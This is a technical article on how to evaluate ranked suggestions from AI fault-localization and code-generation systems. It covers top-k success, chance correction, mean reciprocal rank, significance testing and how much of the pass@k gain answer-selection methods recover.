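Hoyt and colleagues also propose a version that divides S − c by the standard deviation that random rankings would produce. For n problems with the same chance level, this is √(c(1 − c)/n). The variance formula in their appendix must be a mistake, because it gives a variance that doesn't shrink as the number of problems grows. On 100 functions of 20 lines, each with one faulty line, a top-5 rate of 35% is 2.3 standard deviations above chance. On 100 programs of 500 lines, also with one faulty line each, a top-5 rate of 11% is 10 standard deviations above chance, although its corrected score is lower (10.1% against 13.3%). The standardized score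 measures how unlikely the result would be by chance, and it grows with the number of problems even if the system is no better.

Neither adjustment changes which of two systems scores higher on the same test at the same k, since both systems have the same chance level. Hoyt and colleagues' formula for chance, k/N, assumes that each problem has one correct answer, which is equally likely to be in any position, so bugs with several faulty lines need the longer formula above.

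A uniform shuffle may be too weak a baseline. If a failing test runs only 40 of a program's 500 lines, anyone with the coverage data can ignore the other 460, which raises the top-5 chance level from 1% to 12.5%. The random baseline in the Dafny study was already narrowed in this way, and its top-5 rate was 35%. Correcting for that rate lowers the language model's score from 68% to 51%.

### Longer lists score higher

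Raising k never lowers a top-k success rate, because the first ten entries include the first five. When k equals the number of lines, every ranking that includes all of them scores 100%. Wrong candidates don't lower the score, so a system does best by always filling its list.

Suppose a model names one line as faulty in each 20-line function and is right 60% of the time. If a program adds four other lines at random to every answer, top-5 success rises to 68.4%. Adding nine lines instead brings top-10 success to 78.9%. The programmer learns nothing from the random lines and has more code to check.

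Top-k success rates are unreliable for comparing lists of different lengths. Suppose system A names two lines per function and includes the faulty one 65% of the time, while system B names five and includes it 70% of the time. B has the higher top-5 success rate. Over 100 functions, someone who checks every suggestion reads 200 lines to find 65 bugs with A, and 500 lines to find 70 with B. A flags 10% of the code and B flags 25%. If each system's chance level is based on the number of lines it lists, the chance-corrected scores are 61.1% for A and 60% for B.

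Studies should therefore report the average number of lines listed and the share of the program they make up. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether a higher score comes from better suggestions or just more of them.

Some measures do count the cost of wrong candidates. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) uses wasted effort, the number of correct lines ranked above a faulty one. For tied lines, it gives the average waste before the first fault, and a random list is simply one large tie. The expected waste is then

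(N − m) / (m + 1)

or 9.5 lines for a 20-line function with one faulty line, 4.25 with three, and 249.5 for a 500-line program with one.

The same study reports precision at a fixed number of entries, which is the share of those entries that are faulty. This measure penalizes padding less well when each program has one faulty line, because every hit then counts as 1/k and precision ranks systems exactly as top-k success does. A measure that penalizes padding has to divide the number of hits by the number of lines the system actually listed.

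### Where k = 5 and k = 10 come from

According to Rezaalipour and Furia, the usual cutoffs of 1, 3, 5 and 10 are meant to reflect a "feasible" number of places to inspect. Other papers cite more specific evidence. *Can Automated Program Repair Refine Fault Localization?* (2019) states that 73.58% of developers inspect only the top five elements. *Large Language Models in Fault Localisation* (2023) puts the figure at 70% and uses it to justify stopping at five. *Method Calls Frequency-Based Tie-Breaking Strategy For Software Fault Localization* (2021) reports that developers find five elements acceptable and ignore the list after the tenth.

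The 73.58% comes from *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization* (Kochhar, Xia and colleagues, 2016), which surveyed 386 software practitioners in more than 30 countries about what would make them willing to use a fault localization tool. Several of the same researchers later explained in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2016) that the figure is the share of practitioners who would consider a tool successful if the faulty element appeared in the top five. They point out that the survey only asked for opinions and did not observe anyone debugging. Later papers cited the figure as if it measured how far down the list programmers read.

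Accounts of the survey also disagree. *On Usefulness of the Deep-Learning-Based Bug Localization Models to Practitioners* (Polisetty, Miranskyy and Bener, 2019) reports that about 91% of developers set the top five "or better" as their minimum, and that about 17% would be satisfied with the top ten. These groups must overlap, because the percentages add up to more than 100%. Possibly 73.58% chose the top five and 17% the top ten, and the 91% is their sum, which would represent everyone who didn't require first place.

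The survey also only weakly supports a cutoff of five *lines*. Polisetty and colleagues report that about 52% of the practitioners preferred suggestions at the level of methods and about 26% preferred files. Five methods can contain far more code than five lines. The practitioners also cared how often the tool worked. Satisfying 75% of them required a success rate of 75%, which even the best techniques in the literature at the time did not reach.

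### Whether programmers follow the list

Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, observed how 34 graduate students, some with years of industrial experience, used a ranked list. The students had up to 30 minutes to fix each of two bugs, one in a 2,403-line Tetris game and the other in NanoXML, a 4,408-line library for reading XML files. A plugin listed statements in order of suspiciousness, using a coverage-based technique called Tarantula. Clicking a statement opened the code at that line.

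In the main experiment, 24 students each had the list for one bug and ordinary debugging tools for the other. Those with the list took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds on Tetris, compared with 14:14 for those without it. On NanoXML the times were 20:16 and 22:30. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who fixed both bugs, those with the list were significantly faster on Tetris (8:51 against 14:28). But Parnin and Orso chose this group after seeing everyone's results, so the finding is less convincing than a planned comparison.

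Few students read the list in order. In 37% of moves they jumped more than one position, skipping ten positions on average, and each student reversed direction about ten times. Many looked through the list for statements that fitted a theory they already had. The main exception was the students who fixed neither bug, who mostly went through the statements one by one, as top-k success assumes people do.

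A top-k score counts a bug as found at the first click on the faulty line, but finding that line often wasn't enough. Of the ten students who clicked on it, only one stopped using the tool at that point. The others continued for another ten minutes on average.

In a follow-up with ten more students, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty line from 7th to 35th place on Tetris and from 83rd to 16th on NanoXML for one side of the comparison. The average time on Tetris rose from 10:12 to 12:36, but the time on NanoXML also rose, from 15:12 to 18:30, even though the faulty line was now much higher in the list. Neither change was significant. With so few people, a real effect could have gone undetected. The follow-up also provides little evidence about k = 5, because none of the four ranks was in the top five.

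Four students whose list ranked the Tetris fault 35th got around its low rank by opening the 3rd-ranked statement, which was in the same function. The list therefore succeeded at k = 3 if finding the right function counts as a success, but not until k = 35 if only the exact line counts.

Xia and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 36 professional developers from two Chinese companies and 16 real bugs in open-source Java projects. They constructed the lists themselves. The group whose list of ten statements had the faulty one in the first five places took 11 minutes on average to find and fix a bug. The group whose list had it in places six to ten took 16 minutes, and the group with no list took 26. Both lists were significantly better than none.

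This is better evidence that rank matters within the first ten entries, but a single cutoff would miss part of the effect. Top-5 success would be 100% for the first kind of list and 0% for the second, even though the second saved developers ten minutes per bug. Top-10 success would be 100% for both, which would hide the extra five minutes saved by the first.

Both results probably overstate how useful ranked lists are, however. Every list contained the fault, so the experiment didn't measure the harm done by a list that misses it. The other entries were random statements from the program's run. A language model's wrong suggestions are likely to be more plausible and take longer to reject. Many of Parnin and Orso's students also wanted explanations, which a model can give, so the students' habits may not carry over to newer tools.

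### Modelling the path to the fault

The assumption that reading effort equals rank is still common. *Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization* (2023) found that 55% of the experiments it surveyed made this or one of two related assumptions without considering the effect. In *Evaluating Automatic Fault Localization Using Markov Processes* (2019), Henderson, Küçük and Podgurski instead simulate a programmer who doesn't go straight down the list.

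The simulation is a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The states are the ranks in the list and the places in the program. The simulated programmer goes from the list to a suspicious piece of code. Half the time they then return to the list. Otherwise they jump to another part of the same function or to code that runs just before or after it.

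A place's expected hitting time is the average number of moves needed to reach it for the first time. Sorting all the places by this number gives a new ranking, and the score is the faulty code's position in that ranking, so lower is better. A fault far down the original list can still get a low score if it shares a function with something near the top, as the Tetris bug did.

Henderson and colleagues used five programs with artificial faults to compare a technique that ranks single blocks of code with one that ranks fragments of several blocks. They ran both with six scoring formulas, which gave 30 comparisons. The technique that ranks fragments won all 30 by ordinary rank but lost 12 by the Markov score, a few of them narrowly. The results probably differ because ordinary rank counts a whole fragment as one entry. If a fragment of ten blocks comes first and includes the fault, its rank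 is 1. If the other technique gives the same ten blocks equal scores, the fault's average rank is about 5, though the programmer has the same amount of code to read.

The method's weakness is that nobody checked the simulated programmer against real ones. The 50% chance of leaving the list was a default for when no data are available. Parnin and Orso's 37% can't replace it, because it describes jumps within the list, not jumps from the list into the surrounding code. The Markov score is best used alongside ordinary rank, as Henderson and colleagues recommend, to see whether a result depends on how the programmer reads.

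### Matching k to the user

A hurried code reviewer will look at a few suggestions and move on, so the success rates at k = 1 and k = 3 are the most relevant. Some of the students in Parnin and Orso's study gave up on the list after too many false leads. False leads are a bigger problem in code review, because most of the code is correct. Tests of fault localization don't measure this problem, because they normally include only programs with a known bug. If 5 of 100 functions have a one-line bug and the tool flags five lines in each function, at least 495 of the 500 flagged lines are false alarms. A reviewer needs to know how often the tool flags correct code, which no top-k success rate measures.

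An auditor who must not miss a flaw should use the largest k that time allows. The any-line rule is unsuitable because it counts one hit as a success even when several other flaws are missed. Better measures are the share of all flaws found within the first k lines and the wasted effort before reaching the last flaw. The auditor also needs to know how often a flaw is missing from the list altogether. In the Dafny study, this happened for 27.4% of programs with the language model, so an auditor using that model would still have to read the rest of the code.

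An automated repair tool can work through a much longer list than a developer can, because it can try a change at each suspicious place and run the tests. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* estimates that a developer will look at the first 5 or 10 entries and a repair tool at the first 200 or so. The right k for a tool depends on how many changes it can test, and top-5 success may be a poor guide to whether it will reach the fault.

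Repair tools also need a failing test before they can rank anything by coverage. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) tests whether pointing a language model to suspicious lines helps it repair its own failed programs. The study could produce a ranked list of suspicious lines for only 44 failed programs using the tests a real tool would have, but for 177 using extra tests from the benchmark. A top-k success rate for all 177 would therefore include about three-quarters that would never get a list in practice.

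### Choosing k before seeing the results

A researcher who calculates scores at several cutoffs and reports only the most favorable one will too often report a false lead. Suppose two systems are equally good, with true success rates of 30% at k = 1, 60% at k = 5 and 70% at k = 10, and their results are independent. In a large test, the first system has about a 50% chance of leading at any cutoff chosen in advance, but about a 72% chance of leading at one or more of the three. Testing more bugs makes the false lead smaller but doesn't remove the bias.

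The same bias can affect more complicated measures. Henderson and colleagues warn that adjusting the Markov model after seeing the results, or picking the version with the best ones, biases the outcome. They chose their own model before running the case study.

The simplest safeguard against choosing k to suit the results is to set it in advance, based on who will use the list, and explain the choice. When there are several possible users, a study can instead plot the success rate for every k up to the length of the longest list. This curve also shows whether one model leads at small k and another at large k. It should include the chance level at each k and the average number of entries the system had listed by that point.

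If a full curve takes too much space, a table with a few standard cutoffs is a reasonable substitute. The 2021 study of tie-breaking by method calls reports results for the top 1, 3, 5 and 10, with a separate category for faults ranked below tenth. It also counts how many bugs changed category. Its method moved 36 to 44 bugs to a better category and only two or three to a worse one. Reporting these counts makes it harder to hide losses elsewhere in the ranking by choosing a favorable k.

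## Top-1 accuracy, top-k success and mean reciprocal rank compared

Even when a study fixes k in advance, the choice of measure can determine which model ranks first. Suppose three models each list five lines for each of the same ten bugs, and every bug has one faulty line.

| Model | First-hit ranks | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 five times, five misses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
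| B | 1, 3 and 5 three times each, one miss | 30% | 60% | 90% | 0.46 |
| C | 1 three times, 2 six times, one miss | 30% | 90% | 90% | 0.60 |

A has the best top-1 accuracy because it ranks the faulty line first for five bugs, while B and C each do so for three. A's other five lists do not contain the faulty line, so its success rate is 50% at every k. B and C tie for the best top-5 success rate, although C's hits are all in the first two places and a third of B's are in last place. C has the best MRR.

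A also has a higher MRR than B, even though B finds four more bugs. A's two extra first places add 2 to its sum of reciprocal ranks, while B's six hits in third and fifth place add only 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/5 = 1.6.

A tool that shows a single line should use A. A programmer who always reads all five lines would do better with B than with A. There is no reason to choose B over C, because C's success rate is at least as high at every k from 1 to 5.

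### MRR as a weighted average of top-k rates

Let Sk be the top-k success rate. A hit at rank r counts towards Sk for every k from r upward. Now give each Sk the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), which equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1). Adding up the weights from k = r gives

(1/r − 1/(r + 1)) + (1/(r + 1) − 1/(r + 2)) + …

Everything cancels except 1/r, which is the reciprocal rank. Averaging over all bugs then gives

MRR = S1/2 + S2/6 + S3/12 + S4/20 + S5/30 + …

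A list of five can't have a hit below fifth place, so S6 and all later rates equal S5. Their weights and the 1/30 on S5 add up to 1/5, and the formula becomes

MRR = S1/2 + S2/6 + S3/12 + S4/20 + S5/5

For model B, this is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.18, or 0.46.

The weights correspond to a group of readers in which half look only at the first suggestion, a sixth stop after the second, a twelfth after the third and a twentieth after the fourth, and a fifth read the whole list. MRR is the chance that a randomly chosen reader from this group finds a randomly chosen bug. A does well because half of these readers look only at its first suggestion.

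A paper that reports only top-1 and top-5 success still limits what the MRR can be. Bugs with a hit in places two to five make up S5 − S1 of the total, and each has a reciprocal rank between 1/5 and 1/2. MRR therefore lies between

S1 + (S5 − S1)/5 and S1 + (S5 − S1)/2

For A, both limits are 0.50. For both B and C, the lower limit is 0.42 and the upper limit is 0.60, so the two rates alone leave a wide range. C reaches the upper limit because all its hits below first place are in second place. Knowing the top-3 rate as well would narrow the range to 0.46–0.525 for B and 0.50–0.60 for C.

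### MRR with a cutoff at three

Studies often cut MRR off at a fixed rank and count any later hit as 0. Zhu and colleagues built StepFinder, a network that looks for the step at which a team of AI agents went wrong. They use a cutoff of three because they expect maintainers to want a very short list. The resulting score, MRR@3, weights S1 by 1/2, S2 by 1/6 and S3 by 1/3.

The last column below shows the result of applying these weights to the published success rates on 126 failures of automatically generated agent systems. Transformer, TCN and BiGRU are standard types of neural network that Zhu and colleagues trained for comparison.

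| Method | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | MRR@3 from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepFinder | 28.84% | 45.24% | 60.31% | 42.1% |
| Transformer | 25.40% | 41.27% | 56.35% | 38.4% |
| TCN | 23.81% | 42.86% | 52.38% | 36.5% |
| BiGRU | 20.63% | 40.48% | 54.76% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.87% | 22.22% | 28.57% | 21.2% |

TCN and BiGRU differ in the same way as models A and B, though by much less. TCN ranks the right step first for four more failures than BiGRU, but BiGRU ranks it in the top three for three more failures than TCN. TCN has the higher MRR@3 because the metric gives more weight to a right step ranked first than to one ranked second or third.

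MRR can also hide a difference that matters to users. When Zhu and colleagues chose StepFinder's settings for the best top-1 accuracy, its top-1 accuracy was 29.63% and its top-3 success rate was 60.84%. When they chose settings for the best top-3 success, the figures were 26.98% and 64.81%. MRR@3 works out at nearly the same value for both versions, 42.4% for the first and 42.9% for the second, but the first is better for someone who checks one step and the second for someone who checks three.

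The weights can also be used to check a published MRR. According to the paper's text, StepFinder's MRR@3 on these failures is nearly 50%. The rates in the table give 42.1%, and even combining the best top-1, top-2 and top-3 rates from any of StepFinder's settings gives only 44.5%. The published score may be higher because it has no cutoff. In that case, the 39.69% of failures with no hit in the top three could each have a reciprocal rank of up to 1/4, which would allow an MRR as high as 52.0%.

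The paper has a second mismatch, on 58 failures of hand-designed agent systems, that a missing cutoff wouldn't explain. The text puts GPT-4o slightly ahead of the three comparison networks, but the MRR@3 calculated from the success rates is 16.4% for BiGRU and 14.9% for GPT-4o. The success rates are probably the safer figures to cite.

MRR scores with different cutoffs aren't comparable. Model B's MRR falls from 0.46 to 0.40 if the cutoff moves from five to three, while A's and C's stay the same. *MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) describes two public leaderboards for search systems, one scored by MRR over the first 10 results and the other over the first 100. The top-10 success rate has a weight of 1/10 in the first score, and the top-100 success rate has a weight of 1/100 in the second.

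### The dispute over averaging reciprocal ranks

NIST's *Reciprocal Rank*, a slide from the US standards agency's tests of question-answering systems, lists "averages well" among the measure's properties. Some search-engine researchers think nobody should average it. *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided* (Fuhr, 2017) makes this the first of its ten rules.

In an example from Fuhr, two systems each answer three searches. One puts the first relevant document at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and the other puts it at rank 2 every time. The first system has the better MRR, 0.58 against 0.50, but the worse average rank, 2.33 against 2.

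Reciprocal rank falls in unequal steps as the correct document moves down the list. Moving from first to second place lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, and moving from second place to not being found at all lowers it by the same amount. Fuhr therefore concludes that reciprocal rank shows only which of two results is better, not by how much. By that reasoning, one could take the median of such scores but not the mean, and medians would often tie.

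Fuhr recommends averaging the first-hit ranks instead of their reciprocals, since an average of 3 means three times the effort of a perfect list. Diaz (2023) recounts in *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* that Cooper proposed the first-hit rank as a measure in 1968. Kantor and Voorhees later took its reciprocal to give more weight to changes at the top of the list.

A miss has no rank, so an average rank requires assigning it one. In a 20-line function, someone who reads five wrong lines and then searches the rest at random finds the fault in 13th place on average. Counting each miss as rank 13 gives A an average rank of 7.0, B 4.0 and C 2.8. In a 500-line program, a miss would count as rank 253, and the averages would be 127, 28.0 and 26.8. The misses then dominate the averages, and C's large relative advantage over B almost disappears. B has a better average rank than A in both cases, although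 A has the higher MRR.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, base the objection on measurement theory. A statement about measurements is meaningful only if switching to an equally good set of numbers doesn't change whether it is true. "This rod is twice as long as that one" passes the test because switching from meters to feet doesn't affect it. If scores record only an order, any other scores in the same order are equally good, and a comparison of averages can fail the test.

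To fix this, the three researchers proposed spacing the possible scores evenly. For lists of five, the scores for ranks 1 to 5 and a miss would be 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A would then average 0.50, B 0.54 and C 0.78, so B would overtake A even though neither model's lists have changed.

The paper they were answering, Moffat's *Batch Evaluation Metrics in IR* (2022), argued that most existing measures are well founded. Moffat continues the defence in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023) and counts Tetsuya Sakai among those who agree. The main example is a group of eight professors in four grades, who earn $700, $750, $850 or $1,000 a week. Their grades can't be averaged, but their salaries can, and the average of $812.50 is meaningful even though the gaps between salary levels are uneven. Similarly, MRR averages the scores of lists, not the lists themselves.

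Ferrante and colleagues reject the example. They hold that an interval scale, the kind that permits averaging, requires the things it measures to be equally spaced, and that the professors' salaries are not. Moffat replies that the marks on a ruler must be equally spaced, but the objects it measures can be any length. Weights placed anywhere on a beam also have a balance point, which is their mean position.

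Moffat accepts that a different set of scores can produce a different winner, just as a university with a different pay scale would have a different average salary. The scores should match the value that users get from a list. Reciprocal rank would suit users for whom a hit in first place is worth d times as much as one at rank d. Evenly spaced scores would suit users with other preferences, and they need their own justification.

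Moffat is right that the arithmetic is sound, but the salary example makes the case look easier than it is. A dollar is worth the same on any pay scale, but a reciprocal rank of 1/2 has no fixed value until someone shows that second place is half as useful as first.

MRR can be written as a weighted average of top-k rates, which narrows the disagreement. Each top-k rate is the share of bugs that a reader of k lines would find, so it doesn't depend on how the gaps between ranks are scored. MRR weights the top-1 to top-5 rates by 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and 1/5, while the evenly spaced scores weight each rate by 1/5. Averaging the ranks, with each miss counted as sixth place, puts models in the same order as the evenly spaced scores. Both sides are choosing weights, and the choice depends on how people use the lists.

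Limited evidence suggests that reciprocal rank falls faster than usefulness for some users. In the experiment by Xia and colleagues, professional developers saved 15 minutes per bug compared with having no list when the fault was in places one to five, and 10 minutes when it was in places six to ten. The second kind of list therefore saved two-thirds as much time, but its average reciprocal rank is only 28% as high, if the fault is equally likely to be in any of the five places. However, the wrong entries in those lists were random statements, which may have made the lower places seem more useful than they would be in practice.

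Moffat reports that in 2022 a search conference asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that included the objection to averaging reciprocal rank. A study of ranked suggestions can avoid the problem by publishing its success rate at every k, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Further hits, wrong lines and confidence

Top-1 accuracy, top-k success and MRR all ignore any correct candidate after the first. If a bug is on lines 4, 11 and 12, a list that ranks those lines in the top three gets the same scores as a list that ranks line 4 first, followed by four wrong lines.

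This becomes a bigger problem as systems improve. Diaz argues that reciprocal rank has too few possible values to separate strong systems, many of which already put a correct item first. With lists of five there are only six values. If a random ordering of n items has m correct ones, the chance that the first correct item is at rank r is

C(n − r, m − 1) / C(n, m)

If a 20-line function has one faulty line, a random ordering of its lines has a 5% chance of putting that line at any given rank. With three faulty lines, the chance that the first one appears at rank 1 is 15%, falling to 4% at rank 10. Two lists tie when their first faulty line is at the same rank, so in this case even random lists are most likely to tie at rank 1. On several public tests of search systems, Diaz found that ties at rank 1 were far more common than among random lists.

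Diaz's solution, lexicographic precision, works like alphabetical order. It compares the ranks of the first hits in two lists, then the ranks of the second hits if the first are tied, and so on. A list with hits at ranks 1, 2 and 5 beats one with hits at 1, 4 and 5. To average over many problems, one can count this as a win or use the difference between the reciprocal ranks of the second hits, 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25.

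The first difference always decides the comparison, however small. Hits at ranks 1, 19 and 20 therefore beat hits at 2, 3 and 4, which would be the wrong order for an auditor who needs to find all three. Diaz describes the method as optimistic because it judges a list by the user it serves best. The method also adds nothing when each bug has one faulty line, because two models that both put that line first have done equally well on that bug.

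The three measures only partly reflect how many wrong suggestions a programmer has to read. A programmer who stops at the first hit reads 25 wrong lines with model A, all in the five lists that miss the bug, compared with 23 for B and 11 for C. That is 5 wrong lines per bug found for A, 2.6 for B and 1.2 for C.

If A returned an empty list for the five bugs it can't find, the programmer would read no wrong lines, but A's top-1 accuracy, top-5 success and MRR would stay the same. NIST lists this as a limitation of reciprocal rank, which gives a system no credit for detecting that it doesn't have the answer.

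Stated confidence has no effect on the scores either. Suppose A gives its first line a 90% chance of being faulty for all ten bugs. Its confidence is useless, because it is just as high for the five wrong answers. If A instead gave 90% for the five correct answers and 10% for the others, a programmer would know which lists to trust. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is 0.41 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, and lower is better.

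### Testing a difference on the same bugs

Ten bugs are too few to show that C is better than A, even though C's top-5 rate is 90% and A's is 50%. If C found all five of A's bugs and four more, the models would differ on only those four bugs. When two equally good models differ on four bugs, the same model finds all four 12.5% of the time.

This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which suits two models tested on the same bugs. It leaves out bugs that both models found or both missed, because those don't show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each remaining bug is equally likely to have been found by either one.

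Suppose two models are tested on 100 bugs. For 12 bugs, only the first model has a correct suggestion in its top five, and for 5 bugs, only the second does. The first model's top-five success rate is therefore 7 percentage points higher. If each of these 17 bugs were equally likely to favor either model, the chance of at least 12 favoring the first would be that of getting at least 12 heads in 17 coin tosses, which is 9,402/131,072, or 7.2%. Doubling it to allow for a lead in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.14. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1 point behind to 15 points ahead. This is weak evidence that the first model is better, but it is not evidence that the two are equal. With a split of 13 to 4, p would be 0.049.

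Pairing the results bug by bug makes the test more sensitive. If both models found another 58 bugs, their success rates are 70% and 63%. A test that treated these as results from two separate sets of 100 bugs would give a p-value of about 0.29, because it would have to allow for one set being harder than the other.

The same reasoning applies to TCN and BiGRU. TCN ranked the right step first for four more of the 126 failures than BiGRU did. The p-value for that lead is lowest, at 0.125, if TCN also ranked the right step first in every case where BiGRU did. BiGRU placed the right step in the top three for three more failures than TCN, and p for that lead is at least 0.25. Neither lead is reliable, so the change of order between top-1 and top-3 could easily be chance.

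McNemar's test needs yes-or-no results, so it doesn't work for MRR. A researcher can instead draw a new set of bugs at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate both models' scores on it. Repeating this many times shows how often the leader stays ahead. Craswell and colleagues ran 1,000 such trials for each of their two leaderboards. The top system stayed first in 91.2% of the trials on one and 72.7% on the other, and neither fell below third. Fuhr's objection still applies, since every trial averages reciprocal ranks.

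A study that tests several measures is more likely to produce a false positive. Fuhr recommends dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125 for four measures. This correction is stricter than necessary when the measures are closely related, as top-1 accuracy and MRR are.

Running the models several times on each bug doesn't multiply the evidence, as Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks showed. Suppose each model in the 100-bug example gives the same answers on every run, and someone runs each one ten times. The split of 12 to 5 becomes 120 to 50, and treating these as independent results gives a p-value below one in a million, even though the extra runs add no information about the 17 bugs.

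When answers vary between runs, the extra runs do help somewhat. If m is the number of runs per bug and ρ is the correlation between results on the same bug, then n bugs give as much information as

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent results. With 100 bugs, ten runs and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 results are worth about 122. The simplest correct approach is to average each model's results for each bug first, and then compare the 100 pairs of averages.

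Adding new bugs usually helps more than adding runs. With another 100 bugs and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 10 and the p-value would fall to 0.024.

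## Finding the answer and choosing it

When a model ranks the faulty line third, as with line 11 in the 20-line function, the list counts as a top-5 success. A programmer reading down the list still has to reject lines 14 and 6 and then recognize line 11 as the bug. The top-k success rate is the score a system would reach if this step always succeeded. That would require oracle selection, in which a perfect check, such as the hidden tests or the answer key, picks the correct candidate whenever there is one. Without such a check, a person or a program has to choose and will sometimes choose wrongly. The selection gap is the share of problems lost this way.

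### When someone can recognize the right candidate

The gap is small when a reliable check is easy to run. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so a user with ten candidate proofs can check them all and keep one that passes. Tests do nearly the same for programs. They can also provide evidence that a suspicious line is faulty if a patch there makes them pass, as in *SemLoc*. Sometimes an expert can recognize the answer at a glance, as a programmer probably would with the wrong sign in the softmax function. However, most of the students who clicked on the faulty line in Parnin and Orso's experiment kept searching.

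Tests can also accept wrong programs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or 19.8%. Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the project's first version included tests that depended on details of the reference fix, which a valid alternative might not share. The team revised or removed those tests before counting the rejected patches.

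In other settings, there is no test suite to run. Chen and colleagues give the example of code completion, where the user also wants to see only one suggestion. A doctor may need a scan or a blood test to decide between two diagnoses on a list. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* gives figures for three older models on 392 published cases. GPT-4's lists of ten included the right diagnosis in 340 cases (86.7%) but ranked it first in only 214 (54.6%). In the remaining 126 of those 340 cases, a doctor would have had to choose the right diagnosis over a wrong one that GPT-4 ranked first.

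### How much of the gain a selector captures

Chen and colleagues measured the selection gap in 2021 with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt and wrote at least one correct program for 77.5% when given 100 attempts. They also chose one program per problem without using the tests, by picking the one to which the model had given the highest average log-probability per token. This method solved 44.5% of the problems.

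*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) puts such results on one scale, called oracle-gap recovery:

(success with the selector − success with one attempt) / (success with oracle selection − success with one attempt)

A perfect selector scores 100%, a random pick averages 0%, and a selector worse than random scores below zero. Codex-S gained 6.8 of a possible 39.8 points, a recovery of 17%.

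A much larger experiment found a similar gap in reasoning models. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, collected 80 responses from each of 20 model configurations to each of 120 competition mathematics questions. The median pass@k across the configurations rose from 56.49% at k = 1 to 82.08% at k = 80. They then tried several ways of choosing one response from the pool. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, the configuration with the best single-response accuracy:

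| How the answer is chosen | 1 response | 8 responses | 80 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle selection (pass@k) | 75.56% | 85.83% | 91.67% |
| Most common answer | 75.56% | 77.74% | 78.33% |
| Highest total log-probability | 75.56% | 78.45% | 77.50% |
| Highest mean log-probability | 75.56% | 74.56% | 65.83% |

With 80 responses, the pool included a correct answer to 110 of the 120 questions. Voting got 94 right, and mean log-probability got 79.

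Voting gains little from more attempts because they only make the model's most common answer more certain to win. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Eighty attempts will almost certainly include the right answer, so pass@80 is above 99.9%, but the wrong answer will win nearly every vote.

Selection by mean log-probability got worse as the pool grew. A score that sometimes ranks a wrong response above the right ones has more chances to do so in a larger pool. Choosing by total log-probability favors short responses because each extra token lowers the total, and dividing by length to get the mean avoids this. For Codex, the mean had worked better than the total, which could be slightly worse than choosing at random. A rule that works for short programs may therefore not work for long chains of reasoning.

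Hariri and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b on 186 newer problems. They had Qwen3.6 grade each response without seeing the answer key, then compared choosing the highest-graded response with voting. Voting was more accurate on Qwen3.6's own responses (89.25% to 86.56%) and on gpt-oss's responses at medium and high reasoning effort. Grading was much more accurate on gpt-oss's responses at low effort (58.06% to 45.70%). Only a third of those responses were correct, so the most common answer was often wrong, and the grader was a considerably stronger model than gpt-oss. The voting figures may be slightly low because the program counted different ways of writing the same answer as different votes.

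Choosing between patches for real software is similar. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), three models each wrote one patch for every task in SWE-bench Verified, and a fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked one of the three. The selected patches solved 78.2% of the tasks. The three models averaged 76.1% on their own, but the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8%, so selection added only 1.4 points over using that model alone. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) tested selection from 16 patches per task, all written by the same model. The selector scored the patches against a set of written criteria, and the study ran this test for each of two patch-writing models.

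| Candidates and selector | Average attempt | Selected | Oracle selection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-S, 100 programs, mean log-probability | 37.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B, 80 answers, vote | 75.6% | 78.3% | 91.7% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6, 80 answers, vote | 83.1% | 89.2% | 94.6% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b at low effort, 80 answers, vote | 32.9% | 45.7% | 72.6% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-20b at low effort, 80 answers, grades | 32.9% | 58.1% | 72.6% | 63% |
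| Three models, one patch each, model as judge | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Weaker patch writer, 16 patches, criteria | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Stronger patch writer, 16 patches, criteria | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |

Each of these selectors recovered less than two-thirds of the gain. The rows differ in task, model and pool size, so they don't show which method is best in general.

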